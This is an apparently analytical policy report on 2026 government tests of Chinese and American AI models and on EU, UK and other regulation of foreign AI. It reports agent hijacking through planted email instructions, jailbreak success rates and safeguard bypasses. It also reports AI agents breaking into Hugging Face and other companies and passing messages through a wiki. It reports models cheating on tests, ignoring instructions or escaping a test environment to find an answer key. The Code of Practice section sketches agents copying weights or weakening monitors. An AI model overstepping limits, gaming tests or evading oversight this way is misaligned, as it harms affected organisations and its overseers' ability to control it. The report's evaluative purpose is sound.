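In July 2026, the British and American institutes had Kimi K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If its average covers those ten attempts, the other nine ended around step 15 on average.

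The simulation is easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody is defending the network, no security software is running, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers also built in a route to the end, which a real network may not have. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

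One success in ten attempts shows that the model can complete the attack but leaves its success rate very uncertain, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45%. Even a model with a true success rate of 1% would have about a one-in-ten chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model with a true rate of 10% would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so a second round of testing could easily have found no successes.

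The strength of the evidence that Kimi K3 trails American models depends on which model it is compared with. The two most reliable models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, against Kimi K3's one success. If Kimi K3 were as good as the model that succeeded seven times, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 completed the same simulation in two of ten attempts. That is no evidence of a difference from Kimi K3, because two equally good models with three successes between them would always split them at least this unevenly.

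A low success rate may be good enough for an attacker. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 88% of the time. On a real network, however, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models could run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 could do so on none.

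The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer copying Claude's answers would collect few examples of hacking. This fits the scores, but the tests were not designed to check it, and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, soon produced a much stronger model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model on 17 September. In Japan, the government's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 could exploit seven of the same 41 flaws to run arbitrary code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A regulator who judged Chinese models by Kimi K3's score of zero would have had outdated information within weeks.

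### Hijacked agents

To test for agent hijacking, a tester might ask an agent to summarise the day's emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the user's password to a stranger. The agent fails the test if it follows that instruction.

CAISI's earlier work used AgentDojo, a testing system from ETH Zurich that, according to NIST, simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and Slack. The 2025 evaluation found that agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives a phishing rate of 48% for a DeepSeek agent and zero for the American ones.

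CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 with a private test that used invented emails, calendar events and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the one that worked best against each model in each kind of scenario, and then used that attack on new scenarios. This imitates an attacker who practises first. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

Developers can train their models to resist publicly known attacks, so CAISI also used software that keeps generating new attacks against the model being tested. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI tried the new attacks on only one task and one route into the agent, and calls the model "potentially" more robust. Even so, the result is evidence against treating vulnerability to hijacking as a fixed trait of Chinese models, and a buyer worried about hijacking would learn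 more from testing a particular model than from knowing its country of origin.

### Safeguards against misuse

In 2025, CAISI also tested safeguards by sending models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, which is wording designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

GLM-5.2 did much better on a similar test. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often and in more detail than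 the American models. CAISI scored these answers for detail but not for accuracy.

These figures are a lower limit on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2, because CAISI tested only rewording requests, not removing the refusals from the model's weights. A high refusal rate in an open-weight model therefore protects much better against casual users than against skilled criminals.

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but the result is consistent with the finding by CAISI and UK AISI that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop that model from attempting the hacking tasks.

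### The narrative test

For its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI wrote politically sensitive questions that models answered in their own words. There were 190 questions, in English and Chinese, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* and Daily Security Review. Graders checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes.

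Each question has its own list of the party's talking points, and a model's score is the percentage it agrees with, averaged across the questions. If a question about Taiwan has four talking points, an answer that agrees with one of them scores 25%. A model with an overall score of 25% might have agreed with a quarter of the points on every question, or with all of them on a quarter of the questions.

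DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the talking points as the American models, but the ratio for V3.1 in English was only about two.

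CAISI then added more questions and talking points, and tested Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. The model scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and scored very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns that scores on the expanded test can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, so the 26% does not mean Kimi K2 Thinking was twice as slanted as V3.1.

A test in English alone would have missed most of Kimi K2 Thinking's political slant. A Dutch company that used the model to answer English emails would probably have seen little of it, while a Chinese-speaking family in Rotterdam asking about history might have seen a lot.

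CAISI labels a high score "more censored", but a model that refused every question would score zero because it would agree with no talking points. China's rules require both refusals and approved answers, so the score would miss part of their effect unless the testers also counted refusals.

### Are the comparisons fair?

In the capability tests, CAISI switched off the filters around the closed American models, but the public gets them with the filters on. CAISI did this to measure the most a model can do, without refusals lowering its score. This is a fair way to compare technical progress, but it is less useful for judging the risk of crime, because a criminal can use Kimi K3 as it is and would have to get past the filters on an American model. The gap between 32.2% and 76.2% therefore overstates how much more useful the American models are to an ordinary attacker.

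In the hijacking and safeguard tests, CAISI left the American models' filters on but tested GLM-5.2 without any. It argues that this matches what people use, since someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own servers gets no filters with it. Buyers can use the comparison to see which product is safer, but it can't show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully than the American companies trained theirs.

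Hosting can also affect the results. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers. It acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might behave differently, especially in safeguard tests. To check that it had set the model up properly, CAISI repeated some of Z.ai's published tests and got the same scores. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics questions, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. For Kimi K3, the institutes ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. They published the results four days before Moonshot released the weights.

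In the Japanese evaluation, the initial settings made GLM-5.3 look so weak that a less careful tester might have told the government it was harmless. It averaged 0.61 out of 16 points on ExploitBench, far below the older GLM-5.2. The testers then found that on 32 of the 41 tasks it had never submitted an exploit for marking. They changed three settings, including one that controlled whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and its score rose to 8.34, compared with 5.22 for Opus 4.8.

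CAISI's check on GLM-5.2 might not have caught this mistake, because it used question-and-answer tests, which don't require a model to keep track of its work over hundreds of steps. But CAISI did follow the developer's advice on preserving the model's reasoning, which was one of the things the Japanese testers had to correct.

Published scores for the same model vary even without an obvious mistake. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24.4% in the joint assessment six days later. The Japanese institute got 17.5% and then, with the new settings, 21%. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by eight points, which is not much more than this spread. It trails the leading American models by 44 points, far more than such variation could explain.

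CAISI's political mandate also raises doubts about its findings. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous. Lawmakers cited the findings in arguing for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI itself called the results preliminary, as iHLS notes.

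CAISI's answer on bias is that it fixed its list of benchmarks for the V4 Pro evaluation in advance and did not choose them by their results. Its later findings also include several that Lutnick would have had less reason to celebrate, such as V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. For GLM-5.3 it reported about 9.8 points on ExploitBench, more than the 8.7 that Z.ai claimed, although CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task. (An official who wanted to restrict Chinese models could make use of a high score as well as a low one.)

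The mandate probably affects CAISI's choice of questions more than its results. CAISI's narrative test checks every model, including American ones, for the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, but not for the US government's. The test can therefore detect Chinese influence but can't show which country's models are more politically neutral. The other governments behind these results, Britain and Japan, are American allies, so their agreement is useful as a technical check, but they aren't neutral parties.

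### Testing for loss of control

Agent hijacking is a different danger from loss of control. In the attacks that NIST describes, an attacker takes control of the agent from its user. An agent that evades human control acts against the wishes of everyone responsible for it, without an attacker. Nobody had hijacked the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. A model could pass every hijacking test and still resist being shut down, and failing those tests doesn't mean it would ignore an order to stop.

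The hacking tests don't measure this tendency either. Kimi K3's result gives some idea of how far it could get if it tried to escape, but the testers told it to attack, so the result isn't evidence of what it would do without permission.

CAISI studied cheating in its own tests. NIST reports that, in one part of the study, CAISI checked whether models working on 498 programming problems had looked up a newer version of the code that contained the answer. OpenAI's o3 did so twice. CAISI found no cases among the other models it checked, including DeepSeek's R1-0528. The check was mainly meant to show whether the scores were valid, and two cases are too few to compare countries.

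Private testers have gone further than governments. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) describes the same tests in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Frontier Security also reported that Kimi K3 left its test environment to find an answer key. Together, these findings suggest that Chinese models misbehave in some of the same ways as American ones, but they don't show that Chinese models do so more often.

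CAISI already runs Chinese models on its own servers, so it could test them without asking the developer, using the kind of simulation that UK AISI used to study Mythos 5. It could also examine the models' internal workings, which outsiders can rarely do with a closed American model. The same access would help testers look for the hidden differences that worry the House Homeland Security Committee.

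## Do the European Union and Britain treat foreign models differently from their own?

The EU's AI Act sets the same safety duties for a model whether its developer is in Paris, San Francisco or Beijing. The main formal difference is that a developer outside the EU may have to appoint a representative inside it. Britain relies mostly on voluntary testing, wherever the developer is based. In practice, both approaches give officials more influence over American companies than over Chinese ones.

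### Who must follow the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 kept this rule. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it there in the course of business, even for free. According to Mondaq's *Clarifying obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines counted supply through APIs, cloud services and downloadable files. A Chinese company that publishes weights for Europeans to download should therefore be covered even if it has no office in Europe.

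A Dutch freight company that downloads a DeepSeek model does not become the model's provider. Under the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), a company that retrains the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the retraining takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. The US Senate's section 1651 would instead count even a lightly retrained model as a derivative of the Chinese original.

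Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable or influential ones, must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use;
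- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack.

A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, in writing, before releasing a model there. The representative checks the documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer appears to be breaking the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why.

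Developers of free and open-source models don't need a representative, and they are exempt from the duties to keep documentation and inform other companies. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on its use, and let anyone use, modify and distribute it. A licence that requires large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, as some new Chinese licences do, probably fails this test. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk.

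The July amendments postponed the Act's separate rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, Yicai reports. They also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office now has sole oversight of systems whose developer also made the underlying model. This should cover both ChatGPT and DeepSeek's app.

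### Does Kimi K2 pose a systemic risk?

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025, gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The usual rule of thumb, 6 × active weights × tokens, gives

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24

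Kimi K2's original training run comes to about 30% of the threshold. Later training also counts, but it would have to use more than twice as much computing as the original run to take the model past the threshold. This calculation counts only active weights. Mistakenly using all of Kimi K2's weights, about a trillion, would give 9.3 × 10^25, about nine times the threshold.

The draft guidelines also let developers estimate the total from their hardware, which a regulator could use to check the first figure. Suppose a developer trained a model like Kimi K2 on 2,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed. Training should take about 43 days. If rental records showed the chips had been training the model for five months, the true total would be just over 10^25 operations and the developer's figures would be wrong.

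The European Commission generally treats a model that can produce language as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations. Kimi K2's training used well over that, so Moonshot has at least the copyright and training-data duties. Because it released Kimi K2 before those duties took effect in August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can still designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Officials must consider the model's size, training data, training compute, types of input and output, test results and number of users. They presume a high impact on the EU market if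 the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The number of registered users is a better measure for ChatGPT than for Kimi K2, because a company that downloads Kimi K2's weights from Hugging Face doesn't register with Moonshot. Test results would be stronger evidence, and officials can get them by running an open-weight model themselves. If the Commission designated Kimi K2 as a systemic-risk model, Moonshot would lose any open-source exemption and would need a representative. Moonshot could ask for a reassessment after six months. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

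### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice sets out a process for managing systemic risks, including loss of control. A company preparing to release a coding agent might follow it like this:

1. **Identify scenarios.** The company describes how loss of control might happen with this model. For example, the agent might copy its weights to a rented server, or weaken the software that monitors it.
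2. **Evaluate the model.** The company tests whether the agent could do these things and whether it tends to try. It combines the results with outside research to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent evaluators should normally take part.
3. **Set acceptance levels.** The company defines measurable tiers of risk and decides which are acceptable, with a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, it should not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk.
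4. **Mitigate.** The company might retrain the agent, monitor its actions or give access to a few customers first. It must also protect unreleased weights from theft, including by the model itself.
5. **Report.** The company sends the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. After a serious incident, it must send a first report within 2 to 15 days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the harm. The limit is 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death.

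The third step is the weakest because the company chooses its own tiers. One developer might stop if an agent disables its monitor in 1% of trials, while another might accept 5%. The AI Office can challenge a lenient choice, but the Code sets no numerical threshold to compare it with.

The fourth step is hardest for open-weight developers. It requires that safeguards should withstand attempts to remove them, given how the company releases the model. Users can cheaply strip safeguards from published weights, so a developer that releases weights might have to leave dangerous abilities out of the model.

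### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the companies that have signed. Among the developers from the three places:

- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.
- **European Union:** signatories include Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Almawave, Domyn, LINAGORA and Pleias.
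- **China:** no major developer appears on the list, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Meta is the best-known American company to have declined to sign the code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them. The AI Office therefore has to assess each company's own methods, which takes more work than checking them against a common text.

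### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions recent public concern about AI "acting outside human control".

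Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, takes the requests as a sign that the office expects such developers to have appointed a representative already. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients, mostly companies that had not been in informal contact with the office.

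The Commission became more forceful in September. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said the company had filed an incident report. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told advanced AI developers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models. He would not say when OpenAI's report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time.

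In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The office asked, for example, whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of. At that stage it was requesting information, not imposing fines or recalls.

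Constantin also reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI can argue that its research model was unreleased and that it never meant to test the model on real companies. The Commission can reply that the duty to reduce systemic risk expressly covers risks from development. OpenAI's argument seems strong for a model that never goes on sale, but it would be weaker for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 if that model was already available in Europe when it attacked a real company. If the exemption applies, it leaves the same large gap in the EU's protection against loss of control wherever the developer is based.

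According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. That alone doesn't show a breach of the Code. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have run until 25 July, and the company disclosed the incident publicly before then.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to investigate many developers at once. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office gets some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which by September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

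### Britain's approach

Britain left the EU before the AI Act was written, so the Act doesn't cover a developer that serves only British users. In July 2024 the British government said it would seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. Existing laws, such as those on data protection, apply to particular uses of AI, but they don't give developers a general duty to keep their models under control.

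UK AISI began without legal powers to demand a model or stop its release. It tests unreleased models when developers agree to provide them, which gives it early access that a regulator might struggle to compel. But developers can legally refuse, and UK AISI can't order them to fix the problems it finds.

UK AISI can download open-weight models and test them as often as it likes without the developer's agreement. It tests Chinese open-weight models mainly to measure how soon dangerous abilities will be freely available, so it compares their hacking skills with those of closed American models. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI did not lead to any restriction on the model in Britain.

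The British government thus tends to learn about dangerous abilities in American models before release, when a developer can still act on a warning. For a Chinese open-weight model, it may learn of them only days before anyone can download the weights, or afterwards. This difference comes from which developers cooperate, not from a British rule about nationality.

Britain also has few leading models of its own to favour. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to an American company. A British rule against all foreign models would exclude almost every frontier model.

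### The case for ignoring nationality

The incidents of 2026 support rules that apply to every developer, because a European rule aimed only at China would have missed the attacks by American models. Rules based on a model's abilities also spare regulators from deciding how much distillation makes a model Chinese.

A model's country of origin still matters for some risks, such as hidden backdoors in models used for defence. The AI Act allows member states to consider origin in such cases because national security remains their responsibility. Data-protection authorities also have their own powers, which Italy's authority used against DeepSeek.

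The main weakness of the EU's approach is that the same legal duty is much harder to enforce against some developers than others.

| Developer's business in Europe | How the Commission can apply pressure | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Offices and many paying customers, as with OpenAI | Fines, orders and the threat of losing the market | The research exemption and a small staff |
| API sales from abroad | The threat of losing European customers | A fine may be impossible to collect |
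| Published weights only | An order to withdraw the model | The developer may ignore it, and existing copies keep working |

The representative gives the Commission a contact but may not give it any assets to seize, because the Act's fines for breaches of the model rules fall on the provider. If the provider stops cooperating, the representative has to resign, and the Commission loses that contact.

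The Commission also can't treat the websites that host a model as its importers. Freshfields points out that the Act's importer and distributor roles apply only to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, not to general-purpose models. National authorities can act against a European company that sells a product built on a Chinese model if the product breaks the Act's rules. But that company usually can't answer questions about the developer's training or internal tests, which provide the most useful evidence on loss of control.

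The EU could amend the Act to make large hosts check that the developer of a systemic-risk model has a representative and has filed the required reports. Limiting this duty to models on the Commission's official list would spare small projects. The duty would give a developer such as Moonshot a commercial reason to comply, since Moonshot needs European companies to find and adopt its models. It would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

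## Why have other governments blocked foreign chatbots?

Outside China and the United States, governments have mostly blocked foreign chatbots to protect personal data or official information, or because a chatbot made sexual images of real people or insulted a president. None of the orders discussed here cites a fear that AI might escape human control. In March 2026 Russia's government proposed a general power to ban foreign AI, but dropped the idea three months later.

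### Personal data in Italy and South Korea

Italy's data-protection regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the local app stores and was not subject to the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. The Garante found that the app was gone but registered users could still log in through the website. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

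The GDPR applies to a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU. DeepSeek had a weak argument that the law did not apply to it. Under the preamble, a website does not meet this test merely because Europeans can open it, but DeepSeek had until then also offered an app in Italy's app stores.

The order, Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), finds that DeepSeek:

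- failed to answer the regulator's main questions;
- published an incomplete privacy policy, in English only;
- did not give a legal basis for each use of people's data;
- had no representative in the EU;
- stored the data in China, in breach of the duty to keep it secure.

The first three would be breaches wherever DeepSeek was based, and the duty to have a representative applies to companies from any country outside the EU. Only the last finding concerns China, and the Garante did not explain in the order why it considered storage there insecure. In 2023 the Garante imposed a similar limit on OpenAI's ChatGPT and lifted it about a month later, after OpenAI made changes. The DeepSeek order took effect immediately and has no end date.

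South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) had similar complaints but settled them by negotiation. DeepSeek accepted the commission's recommendation to suspend new downloads from 15 February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily. In April the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data, including their prompts, to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025) names one recipient as Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

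The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano and appoint a representative in South Korea. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains that if DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendations would count as an official correction order. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations, published a privacy policy in Korean and resumed downloads on 28 April. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

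### Official devices in Australia and Taiwan

On 4 February 2025 Australia's Department of Home Affairs told federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems and devices. The department's secretary, Stephanie Foster, cited DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the risk that a foreign government could demand the data without going through a court, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. The ban does not cover private citizens or government-owned companies such as Australia Post, HR Career reports, and agencies can get exemptions for national-security or regulatory work.

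Officials disagreed with outside experts about whether the ban was aimed at China. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called it "country agnostic". In an article on Senator Paterson's website, the security analyst Justin Bassi objected that Chinese law, which compels companies to share data with the intelligence services, is a reason to treat Chinese apps differently. Foster's wording supports Bassi, because the risk of secret government demands depends on which government has power over the company.

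The Australian Department of Home Affairs treated DeepSeek much like other foreign software. Its *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, a list of orders under the government's security policy, includes one on TikTok from 2023 and one on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from later in February 2025. In October 2025 the department moved from separate orders to a general "Deny List". Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025) reports that agencies had until the end of that month to remove everything on the list and must also remove anything the department adds later. The grounds for removal had widened to foreign interference, espionage and sabotage.

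Taiwan banned its government departments from using DeepSeek in the same week as Australia, also citing security, according to Fortune (2025). South Korea blocked DeepSeek on government devices on 6 February. This block was separate from the PIPC's case, so it did not automatically end when the app became available to the public again in April.

### Grok's images and insults

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers through the social network X. People had been using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

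Indonesia's communications ministry suspended access to Grok on 10 January. It relied on a 2020 regulation that bars online services from containing or helping to spread prohibited content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*. On 31 January the ministry said it would restore access based on a written commitment from X. A senior official, Alexander Sabar, said the commitment was "not the end of the monitoring process", according to MARKETECH APAC (2026).

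Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January (Bernama, *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today*, 2026). The companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse, according to Michigan Public (2026). User reports would lead to an image's removal only after somebody had made it and perhaps shared it. The MCMC blocked Grok on 11 January and said the restriction would last until effective safeguards were in place (The Star, *No Grok for now, says MCMC*, 2026). It lifted the block twelve days later, after X confirmed that it had added the safeguards (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*, 2026).

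In July 2025, a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's content after the chatbot produced insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. The order protected a politician, unlike the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, which protected people who appeared in fake images.

### Russia drops its ban

The Russian digital ministry's draft law of March 2026 would have let the state prohibit or restrict "cross-border" AI. The ministry said its rules would protect people from "covert manipulation and discriminatory algorithms". A technology lawyer quoted by Osborn, a Reuters journalist, took "cross-border" to mean any foreign model that sends users' data to its developer abroad, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. On that reading, the ban would have depended on where a chatbot sent users' data rather than on whether it manipulated them, and it would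 not have covered a manipulative chatbot running on a Moscow company's own server.

The ban would have affected the public less than it might seem. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* notes that the main American chatbots were already unavailable from Russian internet addresses and that Russians used VPNs to reach them.

Russian businesses objected to the draft because they depend on foreign models. Experts warned that a ban would shut down working Russian products built on open models such as DeepSeek's. In June, the government cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and removed the power to ban foreign AI, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026). President Putin signed the revised law on 26 July, and its first provisions took effect on 1 September 2026.

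The law covers models with at least a billion parameters, another word for weights, which includes some small enough for a laptop. It gives Russian models a privileged status instead of banning foreign ones. From 1 March 2027 a model can qualify as "sovereign" or "national" if it passes three tests, which Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out:

- The Russian state, or a Russian citizen with no other nationality, controls more than half the votes in the company that develops it.
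- It answers users and stores data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia.
- It complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

The Russian developer of a sovereign model must also carry out every stage of development and be able to repeat the whole process. A national model can include foreign parts if they have an open-source licence. The government can reserve sensitive uses, such as state information systems, for models with either status, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Foreign models could then lose part of the market without being banned. Existing systems have until September 2032 to adapt, as Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

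The values test did not yet exist in early October. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes a plan under which developers would disclose a model's architecture and filters, and accredited laboratories would question the model and try to get past its safeguards. The digital ministry, which is drafting the procedure with the FSB security service, would make the final decision. Officials want to turn a presidential list of values into a benchmark. The list published in the March draft included patriotism, a strong family and "the priority of the spiritual over the material", all of which are hard to mark right or wrong.

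One stated aim of the law is technological independence, but its tests allow considerable dependence on China. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using weights from Alibaba's Qwen, and a source quoted by Meduza expected Yandex's model to qualify as national. By contrast, under section 1651 of the US Senate's defence bill, a model built from Qwen's weights would count as a derivative of a Chinese one.

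### Comparing the grounds

| Ground | Who relied on it | What would meet the objection? | Does running downloaded weights locally help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Italy, South Korea | Lawful handling of data and clear notices | Yes, because the developer receives nothing |
| State secrets | Australia, Taiwan | Keeping official information away from the developer and its government | Yes, unless the model has a hidden backdoor |
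| Harmful output | Indonesia, Malaysia | Safeguards that prevent the images | No, because users can remove safeguards |
| Political influence | Turkey, Russia | Answers the government accepts | Only if the local operator retrains the model |
| Technological independence | Russia | A domestic developer and domestic data centres | Partly, though later versions still come from abroad |

Loss of control is missing from the table partly because of timing. The orders against DeepSeek and Grok all came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and concerned chatbots that answered questions or made pictures. The governments that issued the Grok orders assumed that xAI could control its model. Malaysia and Indonesia wanted the company to change what Grok would do, and they restored access once X had promised or confirmed changes.

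Russia's talk of "covert manipulation" sounds closer to a concern about loss of control, since manipulation is one of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' seven warning signs. But the draft law would have allowed foreign AI to be banned without evidence that a model had manipulated anyone. Another part of the draft would have been more useful against a runaway system. According to Soloviova's *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* (2026), it would have required operators of critical infrastructure to log AI incidents and immediately disconnect any system that threatened to cause harm. The final law does not cover AI systems in general. It requires developers of sovereign and national models to keep them secure and write rules for updating and retiring them, which is a much weaker protection in an emergency.

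### What does blocking an app achieve?

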